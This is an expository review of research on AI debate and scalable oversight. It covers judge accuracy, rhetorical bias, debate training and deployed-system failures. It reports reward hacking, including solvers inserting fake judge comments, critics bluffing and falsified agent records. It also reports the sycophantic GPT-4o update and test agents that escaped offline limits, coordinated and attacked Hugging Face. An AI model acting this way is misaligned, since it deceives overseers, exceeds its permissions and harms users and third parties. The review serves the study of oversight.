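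Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects beliefs beyond the question debated. After the debate about the ban, 89 people answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the figure is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may not have carried over at all.

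### The same debates with AI judges

In the other half of the study, AI models were the judges and made more than 75,000 decisions. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models barely changed.

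The researchers then told some judges to start from a false general belief, so that they would have a mistake to correct. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate made the mistaken judges slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, and the well-informed ones slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts that the judge lacks, and these models' training data probably already included the facts. The instruction to hold a belief may also have competed with the instruction to weigh the arguments, which would make the models seem less responsive to arguments than they are.

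### Rhetoric and the verdict

Debate also depends on the judge caring more about a flaw in an argument than about how each side writes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

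The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: building the case around facts the judge had read early on, adding a logical fallacy, using technical jargon, or making the argument longer. Each technique supported the side accusing the culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the other side in the rest. Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

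The first speaker won over 66.9% of judges when using one of the techniques, and 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the speaker using a technique was half this gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, which is unsurprising because only about 75 people saw each technique. The four estimates are similar enough to support a general effect of rhetoric, but they give no reason to think that one technique works better than another.

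In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker used a technique. So the techniques seem to have helped the second speaker catch up, with no visible benefit for the first. Only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, too few to be sure.

Judges were bad at noticing the techniques. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and in 49% of the others. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a technique. Those judges sided with it less often than the rest did (48% compared with 63%). Experience judging debates did not reliably protect people against the techniques.

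Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. The design cannot establish that speaking order caused this difference, though such an effect would be a much bigger problem than rhetoric. The order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier. In one of the stories, a diamond necklace goes missing at a party. Judges who relied on the marks a guest's heels had left in the carpet were usually right, while many others suspected a colonel because his coat had large pockets.

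### How debate can help and still reward rhetoric

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates that differed in style, with no group that judged without a debate. A debate can therefore bring people closer to the truth on average and still favor whichever side writes more persuasively. An honest debater who would otherwise win 58% of the time might win about 49% if only the opponent used persuasive techniques.

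The judges also needed different things from the debaters. Someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist can learn from a debate that Concorde carried passengers from 1976, which largely settles the question. In the debates about detective stories, both sides worked from the same clues but disagreed about what the clues meant. Judges in that study were right only about 52% of the time overall, so rhetoric could not make them much less accurate, but they were unsure enough to be swayed by it.

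Liu and colleagues also left the opposing side's text unchanged when they rewrote an argument, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding. They kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models. Both choices make sense for testing whether judges are vulnerable, but they probably exaggerate how much rhetoric would matter against an opponent who could answer it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose as both debaters became more persuasive.

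The two studies conflict more directly on whether confident judges are more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that people who read ordinary debates on science and technology were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, though this would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts. In the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence may be a useful guide to accuracy only when a debate has supplied decisive facts rather than just a good story.

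### Juries

If single judges are unreliable, one remedy is to ask several. The table shows how often a majority is right when the judges decide independently.

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% | 2% |

Extra judges, like extra raters in RLHF, cannot correct an error that most of them share, and the last row shows that adding judges makes the error more certain. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) considers debaters that learn to exploit such systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. argue that these errors could let a dishonest debater win, as the theory of debate also implies, and that a diverse jury might prevent this because its members would be less likely to share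 an error.

The voting results of Carro and colleagues offer some support, though they come from simulated juries. After the experiments, the researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's verdicts. The vote, weighted by confidence, was right 65.3% of the time. About 61% of single judges were right in a largely overlapping sample, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and the vote probably added only a few points. After debate, the weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time in groups where most members held the wrong general belief, and 86.1% of the time in the other groups.

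Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence kept rising. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

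Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, which fits the argument for diversity. However, those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the researchers cannot tell which kind of diversity helped.

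### Stronger debaters, open questions and training

In all these experiments the debaters knew something that the judge did not, but the judge could have understood it. Anyone can read a 5,000-word story in half an hour or look up the history of Concorde. A system far more capable than its judge might rely on an argument that no quotation or familiar fact could settle, and its false arguments might contain flaws that a person would not recognise even after the opponent had explained them. The gap between the debaters and the judge was probably widest in Carro and colleagues' study, but there the debater on the false side had to defend a sweeping claim, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked, whereas a debater free to choose its own falsehood would pick a less obvious one.

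The questions also had known answers. On an open scientific question, a developer would have to assume that judges would do as well as they did on settled ones. The detective stories are a reason for caution about that assumption, because accuracy among judges who explained their reasoning ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, even though the stories, the format and the people were all of the same kind.

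Training would also change the debaters. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, a debater that wins 58.6% of evenly matched debates through style alone averages 0.17 points per debate, and thousands of debates would reinforce the habit. Its opponent would gain just as steadily by learning to expose the trick, if judges listened. None of these studies trained debaters on human verdicts over many rounds, so they don't show which habit would grow faster.

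## Experiments on AI judges and debate training

Training a model on debate outcomes takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers usually have a weaker AI model judge. A small model judging a larger one stands in for a person judging a superhuman system, but imperfectly, because AI judges make different mistakes from people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but left most AI judges about as accurate as before.

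However, AI models may well do this job in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to reward the next ones during training. People could not read attempts at long tasks fast enough, since a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. Under this plan, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results but don't judge individual answers.

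In most experiments with AI judges, models argue as instructed, the judge gives a verdict, and researchers count how often the verdict is right. Debate training uses the verdicts as rewards, and researchers want to know whether the model learns to give better answers.

### Weak models judging strong ones

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a broad early test of finished debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for right and wrong answers to questions from nine datasets, and four models of varying ability judged the debates. For some questions, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, much like the hidden stories in the experiments with people. For others, such as those in mathematics and logic, everyone had the same information, but most of the judges were less capable than the debaters.

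Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering the question alone was harder to beat. As with human judges, debate helped most clearly when the judge lacked the article. It usually helped in that case, though less than letting the judge read the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly. The weakest judge did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

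The researchers also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on their type. Without an opponent, the judge was as easily convinced when the system was wrong as when it was right, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the system's existing mistakes. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. These models are now old, and the effects may differ considerably in size with current ones.

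### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on simple mathematics questions, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge that accepted whichever answer the model defended would therefore be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

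Their benchmark instead measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

The first probability is the one the judge gives to the true answer after the system argues for it, and the second is the one the judge gives to the false answer after the system argues for that instead. They come from separate conversations, so they can add up to more than 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29 in favour of honesty. The credulous judge gives a probability of 1 in both conversations, so its score is 0.

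In a small demonstration with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because a judge that could question the consultant was easier to manipulate.

The researchers told the models whether to argue the honest or the dishonest side, so the score estimates what a dishonest system would gain, not whether training would produce one. The score is also an average. If honesty gains 0.5 on nine questions out of ten and loses 1 on the tenth, the average favours honesty by 0.35, but a model that could recognise the tenth kind of question would still learn to lie about it.

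### When a critic helps the judge

In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers also had the solver defend its solution without a critic.

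The judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.375 out of 1 because it never identifies a wrong solution. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

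| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from a critic | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
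| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure.

They conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. It is not enough for a model to check solutions better than it writes them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two that didn't benefit. The evidence for this rule is thin. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear from the data whether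 each one matters separately.

Where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found that the critic helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In those five, the judge's ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points. In one of them, gpt-oss on mathematics, macro-F1 was 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm done by the solver's one-sided defence.

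The new results also suggest that judges check less than they appear to. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Doing so works well enough while the critic is trying to be right, and these critics had not been trained to win. A commenter on the post objected that a critic that is free to agree is closer to an assistant for the judge than to an opponent.

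### Training on the verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to win debates against copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read. They compared pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the model towards the speech that made the judge more confident in that side. Before this training, they fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because it had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

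Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the model never learned which answers were correct. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to find better answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on example answers, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems on its own. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

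Each debate begins with the policy writing a solution. The same policy, under different instructions, then writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The solver earns r, the fraction of verdicts that favour the solution, and the critic earns 1 − r. If six of the eight favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both can reason privately at any length, but the critic loses reward if its visible critique exceeds a limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

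They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge scored the solution without a critique. In a third version, an automatic check of the final answer supplied the reward, which gave an approximate ceiling on what training could achieve. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 0.7474 with debate, 0.7263 without it and 0.7730 with verified answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

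(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

This figure is imprecise because the differences are small. The ceiling comes from a single run. If its true value were 0.7585, the bottom of its confidence interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If the ceiling were right but debate's true peak were 0.7369, the bottom of that interval, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method overstates the certainty of the results, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

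### What happens after the peak

The later training results matter more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in the earlier experiments on overoptimization. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

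With a critic, accuracy took longer to reach its peak but then stayed there. The judge's verdicts also remained about as closely related to the truth as at the start. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it no longer impersonated the judge.

A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, which in ordinary RLAIF does not show when accuracy starts to fall. The developer would probably train past the peak of 0.7263, because knowing when to stop requires the answers that the judge is supposed to replace. Comparing the two peaks therefore understates the practical advantage of debate.

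This kind of exploitation is also hard to contain. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well than before, but the ability to win the judge's approval carried over almost as well. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a policy can learn to exploit a reward from a few labelled cases and keep exploiting it in unlabelled states, including ones where it cannot produce the right answer.

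Asking the judge to compare two solutions, much as raters compare outputs in RLHF, did not help either. The researchers rewarded the solution the judge preferred, and the policy learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than single verdicts. They had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps also failed, and accuracy eventually fell further than in ordinary RLAIF.

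### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct and wrong solutions both receive no reward, so the rewards no longer train the policy to prefer correct ones.

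The rules favour the critic in other ways. It reads the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. It also earns more by successfully opposing a correct solution than by conceding. Under its usual instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like a critic told to argue against every solution.

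The word limits kept the game balanced but did not make the critic honest. Sometimes the critic correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. Other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, or claimed in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The limits also have a drawback, because 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

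Brown-Cohen and Kenton would accept a dishonest critic, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the model's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. A solution that survives this criticism has passed a hard test, but if a false criticism succeeds, a correct solution loses reward.

A model's answers can still improve while its critiques get worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells et al. (2026), in which training made solutions to mathematics problems more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. Suppose such objections cut the judge's approval of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but it would approve them more often than wrong ones, so training would still favour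 them.

The two experiments also differ in how much the starting model had left to learn. Wells et al. used a model that could already solve most of its problems, and they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect better use of those tokens rather than new mathematical ability. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models without this limit, but they had to restrict the critic to get their result.

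Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Critics then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and they easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge, and later exchanges had added nothing in the finished debates on code and logic. Replies may therefore help mainly when the judge is too weak to see through a bluff unaided.

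### Does the critic need training?

If trained critics learn to bluff, a developer might prefer an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, tested this in 2026 by using best-of-n sampling to imitate training. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 50,000 texts. They could then select the solutions the judge favoured, the critiques that hurt the solver most, or both, and see how accuracy changed.

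On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

Kenton and colleagues concluded otherwise from preliminary runs in which debate with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF. They consider it essential to train the critic together with the solver. The disagreement may come from how strongly each group optimized the solver. Picking the best of 20 existing solutions can find only tricks that the model already sometimes uses, whereas thousands of training steps can develop tricks that a fixed critic never learns to counter. Arcadia's main experiments also covered just 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit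 from a better critic.

Even a critic that knows the correct answer may struggle to convey it to the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first assessment. Either way, the solver's reward left out much of what the critic could work out.

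### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers can run these experiments on mathematics and code because they can check the answers, but a developer who can check answers has little need for debate. Kenton and colleagues say their most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks such as open-ended research, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Elasky and colleagues are also unsure whether their results would hold on such tasks.

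Mathematics may have made the test harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. So even after the critic exposed an error, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself. A judge of a research plan, by contrast, could reject it as soon as the critic found a serious flaw.

The judge and the policy were also closely related models, so they probably had similar weaknesses. A human judge may have quite different weaknesses from a superhuman system, and these experiments cannot show whether a critic would expose arguments that exploit the human's weaknesses.

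Two debaters that already shared a goal could also cooperate to fool the judge. As a mild test of bad intentions, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But a model that follows an instruction to fail is very different from one that has learned to deceive, and the researchers left tests of learned deception for later work.

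Training can also go wrong when the theory behind a protocol is sound. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover–estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The tasks involved reasoning over long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they report that the incentives still failed.

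For tasks that nobody can check, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and then having a much stronger model, not used in the training, judge whether the answers really improved. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but a mistake that both judges make would still be counted as an improvement.

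## What deployed systems have shown

Experimenters usually study one reward at a time, on questions whose answers they know. Companies train their products on many rewards at once, then release them to hundreds of millions of people or leave them to work for days with little supervision. Failures in deployment can expose problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are harder to interpret than experimental results because there is no control group and much of the evidence comes from the company responsible.

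### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the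 main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how testing each signal separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while each of three new signals scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If one new signal gets 15% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3 = 1.25 points. If all three get 15% each, the main signal keeps 55%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 2 = 0.25 points.

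Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial suggested that users liked the new model. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It relied on much the same judgements as the new reward signal, so behaviour that the signal had encouraged was likely to score well in the trial too. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no launch evaluation tracked. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

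OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). The ratings measured sycophancy poorly because people usually give them right after reading a reply, before acting on any advice. In its first statement, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

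OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let personality or reliability problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. Its explanation is plausible, since controlled studies have found that raters sometimes reward agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account includes no training run that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. According to Fortune, a hacker who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions found changes there that could also have caused the flattery.

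### Proofs that arrive faster than reviewers can read them

When the reward comes from an automatic check, as it often does in mathematics and programming, the raters' ability no longer limits what the system can learn. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition very few people could enter.

Unlike competition problems, research problems don't have known answers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* noted that it is hard to tell without expert review whether a research proof is correct. One way around this is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

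On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, which did not endorse the results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group said that publication was only the start of a process and that people would need time to understand the work.

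An expert who spent a month on each of the 722 manuscripts would need 60 years to read them all. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families, chosen for the prominence of their problems, and used AI for the initial reading. Some manuscripts were 170 or 200 pages long, and none had been peer reviewed. Xie's initial survey listed the main result as formalised in Lean for 19 of the 38 families, but did not include running the code. Reviewers were already busy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 53% more papers in 2025 than in 2022, and 30% more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

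The release is weak evidence about verified rewards specifically. OpenAI has not named the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from training on checkable problems. They also can't calculate its error rate, because the company selected the results. But the manuscripts show what happens to human review when a system can produce a 100-page proof in an afternoon.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

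Lean confirms only that the code proves the formal statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians think it means. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives an idea of how often people get this wrong. Researchers manually formalised theorems from 50 papers and reviewed the results, then had AI models look for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

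Checking that the Lean version of a proof matches the problem is a much smaller job than reading the written proof, and in November 2026 it let people accept a result they could not follow. OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof was 1,147 pages long, and its Lean version had around a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists made this check and said they were satisfied, though they said of the written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

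Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge had chosen the approach, but he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted soon afterwards that nobody outside his team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matched the Riemann Hypothesis.

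These cases come closer than any experiment to showing that people can supervise work far beyond their own ability. As in the theory of debate, the judge reads a tiny part of the argument and can rely on the rest. No opponent is needed, because a fixed program checks every step and an AI system can't persuade it.

However, a Lean proof can be valid even when the accompanying paper is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a simple, true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

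Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

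Reviewers have found errors in written proofs too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify used an older model to find an error in an early draft of a proof after several leading AI models had found nothing wrong in twelve rounds of checks. If each round had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. Either each round had a lower chance than that or the models tended to miss the same errors. These examples are selected successes, so they do not show how many errors OSVerify misses.

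Verified rewards also leave out whatever the check doesn't measure. At a meeting in London in October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing papers that people could barely understand. A model trained only to pass a proof checker gets no reward for explaining why a theorem is true. Outside mathematics, there is often no formal statement to check, for instance when a doctor decides whether a treatment plan suits a patient. Tests can check what a program does, but they may not show whether another engineer could maintain it or how the AI system got it to pass.

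### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. An *agent*, a copy of a model working with software tools, had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline got around both restrictions. Though no person had told them to, they cooperated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

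Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They soon found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

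The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's figures are also evidence that the impossible tasks were a cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The conclusion about motive rests on what agents wrote while they worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although it found those agents often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records an agent had falsified, but all the cases METR saw were small in scale. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

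### How far the attack bears on reward learning

People would have found this behaviour easy to judge. Some agents wrote that attacking another company was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The supervisors missed the behaviour because nobody was watching the right agents, so it was more like an unseen state than a hard-to-judge outcome.

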